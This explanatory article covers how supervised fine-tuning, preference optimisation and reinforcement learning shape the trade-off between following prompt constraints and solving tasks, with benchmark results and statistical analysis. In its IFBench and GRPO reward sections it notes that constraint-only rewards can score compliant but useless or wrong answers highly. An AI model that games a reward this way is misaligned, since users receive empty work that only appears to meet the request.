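# How Supervised Fine-Tuning, Preference Optimisation and Reinforcement Learning Affect the Trade-off Between Following Instructions and Performing Tasks Well

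## What is traded off, and how post-training works

People often give a language model a task, such as a maths problem, along with constraints on the response, such as a length limit or a forbidden word. Capability is how well the model performs the task, and instruction following is how well it satisfies the constraints. A model gets much of both from post-training, which comes after it has learned to predict text from a large general corpus. Researchers have reported since at least 2022 that post-training can raise one ability while lowering another.

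A prompt might ask what four pens and two notebooks cost if pens are 3 dollars each and notebooks are 5 dollars each, and add the constraint that the response must not contain any commas. The correct answer is 22 dollars. A response can get the answer right or wrong, and can follow or break the constraint, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | No commas | Commas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | A: "Four pens cost 12 dollars and two notebooks cost 10 dollars. The total is 22 dollars." | B: "Four pens cost 12 dollars, two notebooks cost 10 dollars, so the total is 22 dollars." |
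| Wrong | C: "Four pens cost 12 dollars and two notebooks cost 5 dollars. The total is 17 dollars." | D: "Four pens cost 12 dollars, two notebooks cost 5 dollars, so the total is 17 dollars." |

Only response A gives the user what they asked for. A model's joint success is the share of its responses that, like A, are both correct and compliant. Accuracy and compliance alone don't determine this share. For example, a model that is correct half the time and compliant half the time could have a joint success anywhere from 0% to 50%.

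### Three claims under one name

"Trade-off" can mean that adding a constraint lowers a trained model's accuracy, that training for either instruction following or task performance lowers the other, or that a model cannot achieve both in a single response. Writers often fail to distinguish these claims, and good evidence for one may not support another.

The drop in task performance from adding a constraint is the easiest effect to demonstrate, because only the prompt has to change and no training is needed. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took problems a model had already solved and derived five constraints from its own solution, such as its word count or a keyword in it. They then posed each problem again with those constraints attached. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 96.7% of the maths problems, but only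 85.0% of the questions that require linking several facts. GLM-Z1-32B, an open reasoning model, solved only 38.2% of the programming problems it had solved before. The effect also appears in much larger models. In *SciMIF* (2026), GPT-5.2 and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 were more accurate on science questions in most domains when the prompt had no added requirements.

To find out whether training for one ability lowers the other, researchers have to measure a model before and after a training stage. The *TUDUM* project (2026) did this while training a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to reason in Turkish. Fine-tuning on Turkish reasoning cut the model's score on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark whose constraints a program can check, from 88.6% to 72.9%. Reinforcement learning on maths then raised its score on the AIME 2024 competition problems to 86.7%, above its original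 level, but its IFEval score recovered to at most 75.7%. Because the training also changed the language the model reasoned in, it is hard to attribute the whole loss to reasoning training. Most controlled experiments of this kind also use open models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, and it is uncertain how far their results apply to the largest systems.

Adding a constraint to a prompt can affect a model's performance differently from training it. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 reasoning models on 420 maths problems with and without constraints. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B satisfied every constraint on only 15.5% of the prompts, and its accuracy was 65.5% without constraints and 67.6% with them. A model that mostly ignores constraints has little accuracy to lose when they are added. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B complied far more often, on 42.6% of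 prompts, and its accuracy fell from 71.4% to 57.6%. Qwen3-32B, a model of the same size, complied on 43.8%, but its accuracy fell only from 72.6% to 70.0%. With 420 problems, a change of two or three points is probably noise but a drop of fourteen is not, so the compliance rate alone does not explain how much accuracy a model loses.

There is little evidence for the much stronger claim that a model cannot do both in one response. Fu and colleagues sorted the responses of four models, none above 8 billion parameters, into the four boxes of the table above. They found fewer responses that were both correct and compliant than only correct or only compliant, and took this to mean that models often sacrifice one objective for the other. But the same pattern would also appear if correctness and compliance were independent. Qwen3-0.6B solved 32% of the constrained problems and satisfied all constraints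 on 28%. Under independence, it would do both on 0.32 × 0.28, or about 9% of prompts, leaving 23% correct only and 19% compliant only. Independence produces the same ordering whenever both rates are below a half, as they were for three of the four models.

The experiment by Qi and colleagues suggests the opposite. Their constraints come from a correct solution that the same model wrote, so the model can evidently follow the constraints and solve the task in one response, but it does not do so reliably.

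A strict conflict is still possible for some constraints. Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. A word limit that includes this working could prevent a model from solving a hard problem, but a ban on commas in the final answer should not.

### From base model to finished model

A base model, which has had pretraining but no post-training, continues the text it is given. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes an example in which GPT-3 was given a French prompt asking for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, which could plausibly continue a page of writing exercises but don't give the user a story.

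OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, in three steps. First, contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to reproduce them. Contractors then ranked several responses to each of another 33,000 prompts, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their preferences. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model on 31,000 prompts to produce responses that the reward model scored highly.

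Pipelines still have roughly this shape. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one in full for a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The Think models in this family go through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then direct preference optimisation (DPO), then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). DPO learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. In RLVR, a program checks responses where possible, although Ettinger and colleagues still use a language model to judge general chat.

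*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides post-training methods by where the responses used in training come from. In off-policy learning, which includes SFT and the usual form of DPO, they come from people, a stronger model or an earlier version of the same model. In on-policy learning, as in RLVR, the current model writes the responses and is trained on the feedback they receive. Off-policy responses can show a model behaviour that it would hardly ever produce by itself, while on-policy responses expose the mistakes it actually makes.

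### What each method optimises

In SFT the aim is to make the example responses more probable. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, use a loss that, for a prompt $x$, amounts to

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to response $y$, and $\pi^*$ is the ideal model that the examples are assumed to come from. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over those examples. For a single example response, the loss is minus the logarithm of the response's probability. This loss is a sum over the response's tokens (words or pieces of words). A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6.

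This sum does not distinguish the tokens that make an answer correct from those that satisfy a constraint. If the examples contain long, correct reasoning but no constraints, the loss has no term for compliance. If the response in an example breaks a constraint in its prompt, training makes that breach more likely.

Preference optimisation needs only a judgement that one response beats another. For the reward model behind InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used, for each pair, the loss

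$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $y_w$ the response that the contractor preferred, $y_l$ the other one, and $\sigma$ a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred response's score pulls ahead. DPO applies a similar comparison to the language model itself.

A preference label applies to the whole response, so its effect on the trade-off depends on what the preferred responses have in common. For Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues treated responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as preferred and those from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as rejected, without judging them individually. These pairs favour whatever the larger model does differently, whether in correctness, compliance or style.

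Reinforcement learning has no example to copy. The model writes responses, something scores them, and training shifts probability towards responses with higher scores. Chen and colleagues give the standard objective, which training tries to make as large as possible:

$$J_{\text{RL}}(\theta;x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\big].$$

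The first term is the average reward of the model's own responses. The second penalises moving away from $\pi_{\theta_0}$, the model at the start of this stage, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight.

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Suppose a model uses commas in half its responses, and training cuts this to one in ten. If we consider only whether a response contains commas, the divergence of the new model from the old is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the rate had not changed, the divergence would be zero. The measure is not symmetric, and swapping the two models gives about 0.51. Chen and colleagues show that SFT minimises the divergence in one direction and reinforcement learning in the other, which may be related to why reinforcement learning often causes less forgetting than SFT.

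The reward can be for a right answer (a correctness reward) or for meeting the stated constraints (a constraint reward). Olmo 3 uses both, on separate prompts. For a maths prompt, a program compares the final answer with a reference and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For an instruction-following prompt, a set of functions returns 1 if the response satisfies every constraint and 0 otherwise. The Think models trained on 30,186 prompts of each kind.

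### GRPO on four responses

Most of the reinforcement learning experiments in this field use GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older algorithm behind InstructGPT, PPO, needs an additional model, typically about as large as the one in training, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and takes the group's average reward as the expectation. Each response then gets an advantage,

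$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token of a response with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and every token of one with a negative advantage less likely, within a cap on how much a single update can change.

Suppose the model samples exactly the four responses about pens and notebooks. The table gives each response's reward under three possible schemes, with the advantage in brackets.

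| Response | Correctness reward | Constraint reward | Reward only if both hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: correct, no commas | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+1.73) |
| B: correct, commas | 1 (+1.00) | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−0.58) |
| C: wrong, no commas | 0 (−1.00) | 1 (+1.00) | 0 (−0.58) |
| D: wrong, commas | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−0.58) |

Under the correctness reward, A and B are reinforced equally, so this group doesn't train the model either to use or to avoid commas. But if responses with commas are correct more often, perhaps because they set out their working more fully, the reward will indirectly reinforce commas, and compliance can fall. Under the constraint reward, the wrong answer C scores as well as A. Only the last scheme singles out the response the user wanted, but it gives no signal when none of the four sampled responses is both correct and compliant, because their rewards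 are then equal and their advantages are all zero.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often samples far more responses per prompt than earlier methods, because it calculates each response's advantage entirely by comparison with other responses to the same prompt. The *DeepSeekMath* experiments used 64 responses per prompt.

Practice has also moved away from the textbook version. Ettinger and colleagues discard groups in which every response earns the same reward. They do not divide by the standard deviation, because doing so inflates the advantages on prompts where nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail. They also drop the KL penalty, which they describe as common practice, and in their experience removing it did not destabilise training. Anyone relying on the penalty to protect a model's other abilities should therefore check that the pipeline still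 includes it.

### The alignment tax

InstructGPT drew attention to the idea that post-training can make a model worse at some tasks. Ouyang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback lowered GPT-3's scores on several public benchmarks, and called this an "alignment tax". They then tried mixing in pretraining gradients, so that alongside each update towards higher reward, the model took one that made ordinary pretraining text more probable. This adds a third term to the objective above, $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\log \pi_\theta(x)]$, where the average is over pretraining text $x$ and $\gamma$ is the term's weight. These scores are for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in each prompt.

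| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | Reinforcement learning | With pretraining gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD v2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, sentence completion (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The recovery looks less complete without worked examples. On DROP without them, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the model after reinforcement learning scored 13.1, and the version with pretraining gradients scored 15.2. SFT alone had already lowered the score to 15.8, so most of the drop came before reinforcement learning. Scores did not fall on every benchmark. With worked examples, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 61% to 71% on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another.

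Increasing the KL penalty did not have the same effect. When Ouyang and colleagues raised it to 100 times its default on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the losses in benchmark performance remained and the reward dropped sharply.

Contractors judged that the InstructGPT models met explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3 did. The same training therefore improved instruction following and lowered scores on some capability benchmarks. The benchmarks did not test what happens when a user adds a constraint to a problem, so they do not show whether one response can both meet the constraint and solve the problem well.

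The term has since spread to safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a model's score on a general set of evaluations before safety training, minus its score afterwards. Both versions concern only the damage that training for good behaviour does to capability.

The question is now wider because developers also train models heavily for reasoning, which can damage instruction following, as it did in the Turkish model. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) compares the energy used to train the two 32-billion-parameter variants of Olmo 3 after they branch off from a shared model. Post-training the Think variant took 17 times as much data-centre energy as post-training the Instruct variant, which answers without a chain of thought. Generating responses for reinforcement learning accounted for 87% of the energy used to post-train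 Think, and those responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens.

Training on this scale does not have to make a model worse at following instructions. Morrison and colleagues report that RLVR with a mixture of rewards raised Olmo 3's scores over the DPO stage by 8 to 13 points on instruction following and by 5 to 6 points on complex reasoning. However, some of the benchmarks test constraints and others test hard problems, so the results don't show how often a single response follows the constraints and also solves the problem.

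## Measuring the conflict in a finished model

IFEval, the most widely used benchmark of instruction following, cannot reveal a trade-off by itself because it measures only whether responses meet the constraints, not how well they perform the task. Later benchmarks measure both. The size of the measured conflict depends heavily on what researchers compare the constrained responses with.

### Scoring the constraints alone

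Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built IFEval from 25 constraint templates that a short program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. They attached one to three constraints to each simple request, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the phrasing, and then edited the results by hand to produce 541 prompts. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, in fewer than 487 words. IFEval checks only the word limit, so a ten-word response that names the wrong person passes.

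An IFEval score can refer to any of four metrics. The prompt-level score is the share of prompts on which the response satisfies every constraint, while the instruction-level score is the share of individual constraints satisfied. Each has a strict and a loose version. Loose scoring also passes a response that would comply without its first line, its last line, the asterisks used for bold text, or any combination of these. As a result, an opening line such as "Sure, here it is:" need not cause a failure, but a response that runs a line over its word limit can also pass.

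The choice of score matters when comparing papers. GPT-4's responses in 2023 scored 76.9% at the prompt level with strict checks and 85.4% at the instruction level with loose checks. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Fu and colleagues report a prompt-level score of 81.0%, and Qi and colleagues report an instruction-level score of 87.4%. The difference in level probably accounts for much of the gap.

IFEval no longer separates good models well. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that many leading models scored above 80%, some with as few as 2 billion parameters. Pyatkin and colleagues argue that models have overfitted to IFEval's 25 templates, which some developers use to generate training data. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 58 new constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions or using only words whose length is a prime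 number. They attached these to 300 unreleased prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. In a second setting, the model answers the request and then has to rewrite its answer to satisfy the constraint. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50% on IFBench.

That gap is weaker evidence of overfitting than it looks, because Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately included difficult constraints. A model could score lower on IFBench because the constraints are unfamiliar or simply because they are harder. The gap also persists in small models after training on constraints. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026), a Qwen3-4B model trained this way scored 83.9% on IFEval and 37.7% on IFBench.

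Some IFBench constraints come close to a strict conflict with the task. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear more than once. A usable recipe is hard to write without repeating common words such as "the" or ingredient names such as "mascarpone". A model can get full marks for a list of words that meets the constraint but is useless as a recipe, and training on such marks can encourage compliant but empty answers.

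### MathIF

To score correctness and compliance in the same response, researchers need a task whose answer a program can also check. Fu and colleagues chose maths for MathIF, the benchmark they used to compare 23 reasoning models. They took 90 problems from each of four sources, ranging from primary-school word problems (GSM8K) to olympiad problems, and added all 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. They then attached 15 types of IFEval-style constraints. A third of the 420 prompts have one constraint, a third two and a third three.

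For a response to a prompt with $n$ constraints, let $I_i$ be 1 if the response satisfies constraint $i$ and 0 if it does not. The hard accuracy and soft accuracy of the response are

$$\text{HAcc} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} I_i, \qquad \text{SAcc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i.$$

A response that satisfies two of its three constraints has a hard accuracy of 0 and a soft accuracy of 0.67. A model's hard and soft accuracy are these values averaged over all prompts. Correctness is measured separately and depends only on whether the final answer matches the reference.

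Qwen3-14B had the highest hard accuracy of the 23 models, at 50.71%, and a soft accuracy of 67.06%. Size was a poor guide to compliance. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B had a hard accuracy of 41.43%, lower than Qwen3-4B's 44.05%. When the prompts included constraints, correctness fell in 21 of the 23 models, by 1 to 23 points. The median change across all 23 was a fall of 9.5 points.

Part of that fall may come from how answers are scored. MathIF requires an exact match, so a constraint to write everything in capital letters or to wrap the response in quotation marks could make the scoring program miss a right answer. The constraints are also arbitrary, so some, such as tight word limits, may simply make a problem harder.

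Qwen3-14B's hard accuracy was 63.6% on prompts with one constraint, 40.7% with two and 47.9% with three. The rise from two to three is unexpected, because each added constraint is another way to fail. Soft accuracy also rose, from 60.7% with two constraints to 76.9% with three. Fu and colleagues suggest that extra constraints may help a model to follow each one. But the triples may contain easier constraints by chance, since the study drew only 15 triples, compared with 30 pairs.

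Compliance also depends on how difficult the problem is. Qwen3-14B satisfied every constraint on 71% of the GSM8K prompts but only 20% of the AIME ones. Most of the stronger models show a similar decline, although Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B complied on 16% of the GSM8K prompts and 18% of the AIME ones. This makes it harder to infer a trade-off from pooled results.

The 50.71% figure applies to open models of 2025 with at most 70 billion parameters, so current systems may score higher. Later scores are hard to compare with it because researchers have changed the test. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026), for example, leaves out the GSM8K problems, which makes the test harder, but counts each constraint separately under loose scoring, which makes the scoring more lenient.

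### SustainScore

Qi and colleagues took constraints from the model's own solutions to avoid making a problem harder or impossible. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers each problem without constraints, and Qi and colleagues keep only the problems it solves.
2. For each kind of task, GPT-5 drafts a list of possible constraints on length, keywords, method, style and structure.
3. Scripts measure the length and keywords of each correct solution, and Qwen3-32B describes its method, style and structure. These properties become constraints.
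4. The model answers each problem again with five constraints attached, one of each type and in random order.

SustainScore is the share of these problems that the model still solves:

$$\text{SustainScore}_M = \mathbb{E}_{x \in X_{\text{succ}},\; c \sim \text{Gen}(M(x))}\big[s_x(M(x \oplus c))\big].$$

Here $X_{\text{succ}}$ is the set of problems that model $M$ initially solved, $M(x)$ is its solution to problem $x$, and $\text{Gen}$ turns that solution into constraints $c$. The symbol $\oplus$ means that the constraints are placed after the problem in the prompt, and $s_x$ is 1 for a response that solves $x$ and 0 otherwise.

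The formula measures only correctness, so a model that followed none of the five constraints and repeated its first solution would score 100%. This is a particular problem when comparing training methods that produce models with very different compliance rates.

The constraints can also interfere with the task, although they are designed not to. Qi and colleagues checked 200 of them by hand and found that 195 matched the original solution. If this 2.5% error rate applies independently to each of the three constraints that Qwen3-32B writes for a prompt, about 7% of prompts contain at least one that the original solution broke. Even a constraint that the original solution meets can be hard to follow deliberately. A model that can write 18 sentences without counting them may have to plan or pad its answer when told to write at least 18.

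The test set has 1,000 maths problems, 1,200 multi-hop questions (which require linking several facts) and just over 300 programming problems. The table gives results for eight of the 21 models, with their instruction-level IFEval scores for comparison. All figures are percentages.

| Model | IFEval | Maths | Multi-hop questions | Code | Overall SustainScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
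| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.5 | 96.7 | 85.0 | 92.6 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | 94.0 | 97.8 | 83.2 | 84.7 | 88.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 92.5 | 94.8 | 77.4 | 90.1 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.2 | 91.3 | 73.9 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.9 | 94.3 | 83.6 | 50.8 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 86.7 | 90.3 | 70.6 | 42.8 | 67.9 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 90.5 | 89.9 | 66.5 | 38.2 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 53.8 | 65.3 | 65.6 | 61.6 | 64.1 |

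Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, and no model kept all of its performance in any domain. IFEval scores were a poor predictor of SustainScores. Ten of the 21 models scored between 90% and 94% on IFEval, but their overall SustainScores ranged from 64.9% to 91.4%. Losses were largest in code, where seven models solved fewer than 60% of the programming problems they had solved before.

### How much of the drop comes from constraints

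Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct has a SustainScore of 90.3%, but constraints account for only part of the 9.7-point loss. In a control experiment, Qi and colleagues padded each maths problem to the length of its constrained version without adding a constraint or changing the meaning. The model then solved 93.2% of the problems it had solved before, so 6.8 of the 9.7 points were lost even without a constraint.

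| Model | Longer paraphrase, no constraint (%) | With constraints (%) | Net effect of constraints (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 93.2 | 90.3 | −2.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.5 | 91.3 | −4.2 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B | 95.7 | 91.1 | −4.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92.6 | 87.2 | −5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 92.7 | 86.5 | −6.2 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 97.9 | 89.9 | −8.0 |

The loss from paraphrasing is not negligible, although Qi and colleagues describe it that way. Averaged over the six models, scores drop by 5.4 points on the paraphrased problems, about half the 10.6-point drop on the constrained ones. GLM-Z1-32B is the exception, since paraphrasing accounts for only 2.1 points of its 10.1-point drop. The smallest net effect, 2.9 points on roughly 730 problems, is not much larger than sampling error could produce.

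We should expect some drop because the test includes only problems the model has already solved. Suppose a model always solves 60 out of 100 problems, never solves another 20, and solves each of the remaining 20 half the time. On its first attempt it solves about 70, including 10 of the borderline problems. When it tries those 70 again, it solves the same 60 but only about 5 of the 10, so it scores about 65 out of 70, or 93%. The model has not become worse. It would still solve about 70 of the original 100, but the test excludes the borderline problems it missed the first time, about 5 of which it would now solve.

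Qi and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token, so repeating an identical prompt should change very little. But new wording can change whether a model solves a borderline problem. Every problem in the set starts out solved, so any changed result lowers the score.

The same effect may explain part of another result. When Qi and colleagues raised the number of required keywords in maths problems from 1 to 16, SustainScore fell sharply up to five keywords and then levelled off. They conclude that five constraints are enough for the test. A model would produce a similar curve if it started failing borderline problems as soon as the prompt changed, and failed few others as more keywords were added.

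The paraphrase control covers only maths, but it may matter more for the multi-hop questions. Models solved between 13% and 45% of those questions without constraints, so borderline successes could make up a larger share of the solved questions. Without the control, there is no way to tell whether the 85.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on these questions mostly reflects constraints or selection.

MathIF avoids this flaw because it keeps the problems a model fails as well as those it solves. The two benchmarks give roughly similar results for Qwen3-32B. Constraints lowered its MathIF correctness by 3.6% in relative terms, and its net loss in the table above is 4.2 points. The benchmarks use different problems and constraints, so the match could be a coincidence. Still, constraints seem to lower accuracy in most models, though by much less than the raw SustainScore suggests.

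Changing the prompt did not remove the loss. Qi and colleagues tried putting the constraints first, telling the model to prioritise correctness over the constraints, and telling it to think before writing a compliant answer. None of these changes helped all six models. Prioritising correctness raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 87.2% to 90.0%, while thinking first lowered GLM-Z1-32B's from 89.9% to 77.9%.

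### How constrained responses fail

Qi and colleagues read 50 failed responses and found two main types of failure. One is reasoning errors, where the model makes a mistake in solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made one on a primary-school problem about three people who own crabs, with constraints that included writing at least 18 sentences and avoiding the word "metal". It correctly worked out that the three people had 40, 36 and 46 crabs, but added these up to 86 instead of 122, and did not catch the mistake in a section headed as a verification.

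In an output specification error, the model finds the right solution but breaks a requirement of the task itself. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote correct logic for a C function that decides whether two intervals intersect. One constraint required the word "close" in function or variable names, so the model renamed the function. The task had specified the function's name, so a program that calls it by that name will fail. A variable with "close" in its name would have satisfied both requirements.

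Errors like this help explain the low scores on code. When one keyword constraint was added, the smaller models still solved 70.0% of the programming problems they had solved without it. With one structure constraint, they still solved 87.4%. The corresponding figures for maths were 89.0% and 90.3%. A renamed function is a failure for the user, but it does not show that the model has become worse at programming.

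On maths, Qi and colleagues used a language model to identify failed responses that contained a correct solution. Models that answer directly made more reasoning errors, while models that write a chain of thought often solved the problem but got the output format wrong. Better formatting might therefore recover some of the lost performance in chain-of-thought models.

Qi and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. A model uses attention to weigh earlier tokens when it produces the next one. At each step, they found the smallest set of tokens that received half of the attention, then divided the share of constraint tokens in this set by their share of the whole context. If constraints make up 10% of the context but 30% of the heavily attended tokens, the score is 3. They averaged the score over the last four layers of each model.

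In seven models, failed maths responses had higher scores than successful ones at most steps, and the gap widened towards the end. Qi and colleagues suggest that too much attention to constraints interferes with reasoning, but this evidence is only correlational. A model might attend more to the constraints because its reasoning has already gone wrong, or a hard combination of constraints might cause both the attention and the failure. The score also rises as a response grows, even if the constraints' share of the heavily attended tokens stays the same, because the constraints become a smaller part of the context. A fair comparison therefore needs responses of similar length.

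Fu and colleagues came closer to testing the cause by changing how prominent the constraint was. They inserted the word "Wait" at the end of the chain of thought and then repeated the constraint. In Qwen3-32B, hard accuracy rose from 43.8% to 59.3% and correctness fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, hard accuracy rose from 17.1% to 21.7% and correctness fell from 31.7% to 22.4%. The change also made the reasoning longer, so the repeated constraint may not account for the whole drop in correctness.

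Fu and colleagues treat this as a trade-off in which improving one ability weakens the other. The user may still benefit overall. If correctness and compliance were independent, the share of responses that were both correct and compliant would have risen from 31% to 38% for Qwen3-32B and fallen from 5.4% to 4.8% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Finding the actual change requires counting the responses that are both.

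### Joint success

Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, counted them for Qwen3-8B-Base and two models trained from it with RLVR, one using a correctness reward on maths and the other a constraint reward. Each model wrote 16 responses to each of 290 MathIF prompts. Wei and colleagues excluded some prompts, including those whose answers couldn't be checked by a simple comparison with the reference.

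They did the same with 290 prompts from *ReasonIF* (2025), a benchmark whose constraints apply to the chain of thought. In the original tests of six reasoning models, average compliance was 15.6% for constraints on the chain of thought and 57.3% for constraints on the main response.

The table compares the joint success that Wei and colleagues observed with the rate that independence predicts.

| Benchmark | Model | Correct | Compliant | Both, if independent | Both, observed |
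| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MathIF | Base model | 0.359 | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.094 |
| MathIF | Correctness reward | 0.472 | 0.253 | 0.119 | 0.118 |
| MathIF | Constraint reward | 0.377 | 0.431 | 0.162 | 0.148 |
| ReasonIF | Base model | 0.467 | 0.239 | 0.112 | 0.109 |
| ReasonIF | Correctness reward | 0.522 | 0.235 | 0.123 | 0.126 |
| ReasonIF | Constraint reward | 0.438 | 0.391 | 0.171 | 0.171 |

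Five of the six observed rates lie within half a point of the product. The exception is the rate on MathIF for the model with the constraint reward, which is 1.4 points below the product. Of that model's compliant responses, 34% were correct, compared with 40% of its non-compliant ones. A trade-off would produce a gap in this direction, but the gap is small, each model comes from a single training run, and Wei and colleagues do not claim statistical significance.

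Of the base model's MathIF responses, 9.4% were both correct and compliant, 26.5% were only correct and 15.6% were only compliant. Fu and colleagues read this pattern as a trade-off, but few responses achieved both because the model was bad at both solving the problems and following the instructions. Its compliant responses were correct slightly more often than its non-compliant ones, at 38% against 35%.

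The same arithmetic bears on Wei and colleagues' main conclusion from the table, that gains in one ability carry over only partly to joint success. The correctness reward raised correctness on MathIF by 11.3 points but joint success by only 2.4. But if only a quarter of responses comply, and compliance is independent of correctness, roughly a quarter of any gain in correctness carries over to joint success. Independence predicts a rise in joint success of 3.0 points for the correctness reward. For the constraint reward, it predicts 7.3 points, compared with an observed rise of 5.5. Independence therefore explains most of the apparent shortfall without any conflict between the two abilities, though a small part remains.

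If compliance and correctness are independent, a one-point gain in the weaker ability raises joint success more, which matters when deciding what to train next. In the base model, an extra point of compliance adds 0.36 points to joint success, while an extra point of correctness adds 0.25.

### What pooled results can hide

A pooled result that matches independence does not rule out a trade-off within each prompt. Imagine a benchmark in which half the prompts are easy and half are hard, and a model that gives these results:

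| Prompts | Correct | Compliant | Both, if independent | Both, observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy half | 80% | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| Hard half | 20% | 20% | 4% | 0% |
| All prompts | 50% | 40% | 20% | 20% |

In each half, the model is both correct and compliant as rarely as its two rates allow, and on the hard prompts it never is. Correctness and compliance still look perfectly independent in the bottom row because easy prompts raise both, which raises the pooled joint rate by as much as the conflict lowers it.

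The general relation splits the gap into two parts. Let $a_i$, $f_i$ and $j_i$ be the shares of responses to prompt $i$ that are correct, compliant and both, and let $a$, $f$ and $j$ be their averages over $N$ prompts. Then

$$j - af = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(j_i - a_i f_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(a_i - a)(f_i - f).$$

The first sum is negative if correct responses to a given prompt comply less often than incorrect ones. The second is positive if the model complies more often on prompts that are easier to solve. In the invented example, they are −6 and +6 points.

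Two findings suggest that the second sum is positive in practice. Qwen3-14B complied far more on primary-school problems than on competition ones, and *ReasonIF* reports an average correlation of 0.784 between a model's accuracy and its compliance across problem sources. If the models that Wei and colleagues tested behave this way, the near-independence in their results could hide a modest conflict within prompts. But they may not, since compliance in some models, such as Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, hardly varies with difficulty. Sixteen responses per prompt are enough to estimate the two sums separately, but the averages in the table combine them.

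Constraints could lower a model's accuracy even if the first sum is zero. A constraint could distract the model equally in all its responses, whether or not they comply, so that correctness and compliance remain independent while accuracy falls. To detect this, researchers would have to pose each problem in its original form, as a paraphrase of equal length, and with constraints. They would also have to keep the problems the model fails as well as those it solves, and score several responses to each version.

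## Supervised fine-tuning

Developers use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in two ways that affect the trade-off differently. Some train on direct answers, either to turn a base model into an assistant or to adapt an existing assistant to a field such as law. Others train a smaller model on long chains of thought from a stronger reasoning model, to teach it to reason in the same style. Both uses can make a model worse at following instructions, but it is less clear whether they make it worse at solving a problem once a user adds constraints. For models trained on chains of thought, the answer differs between maths and code.

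### How imitation displaces existing behaviour

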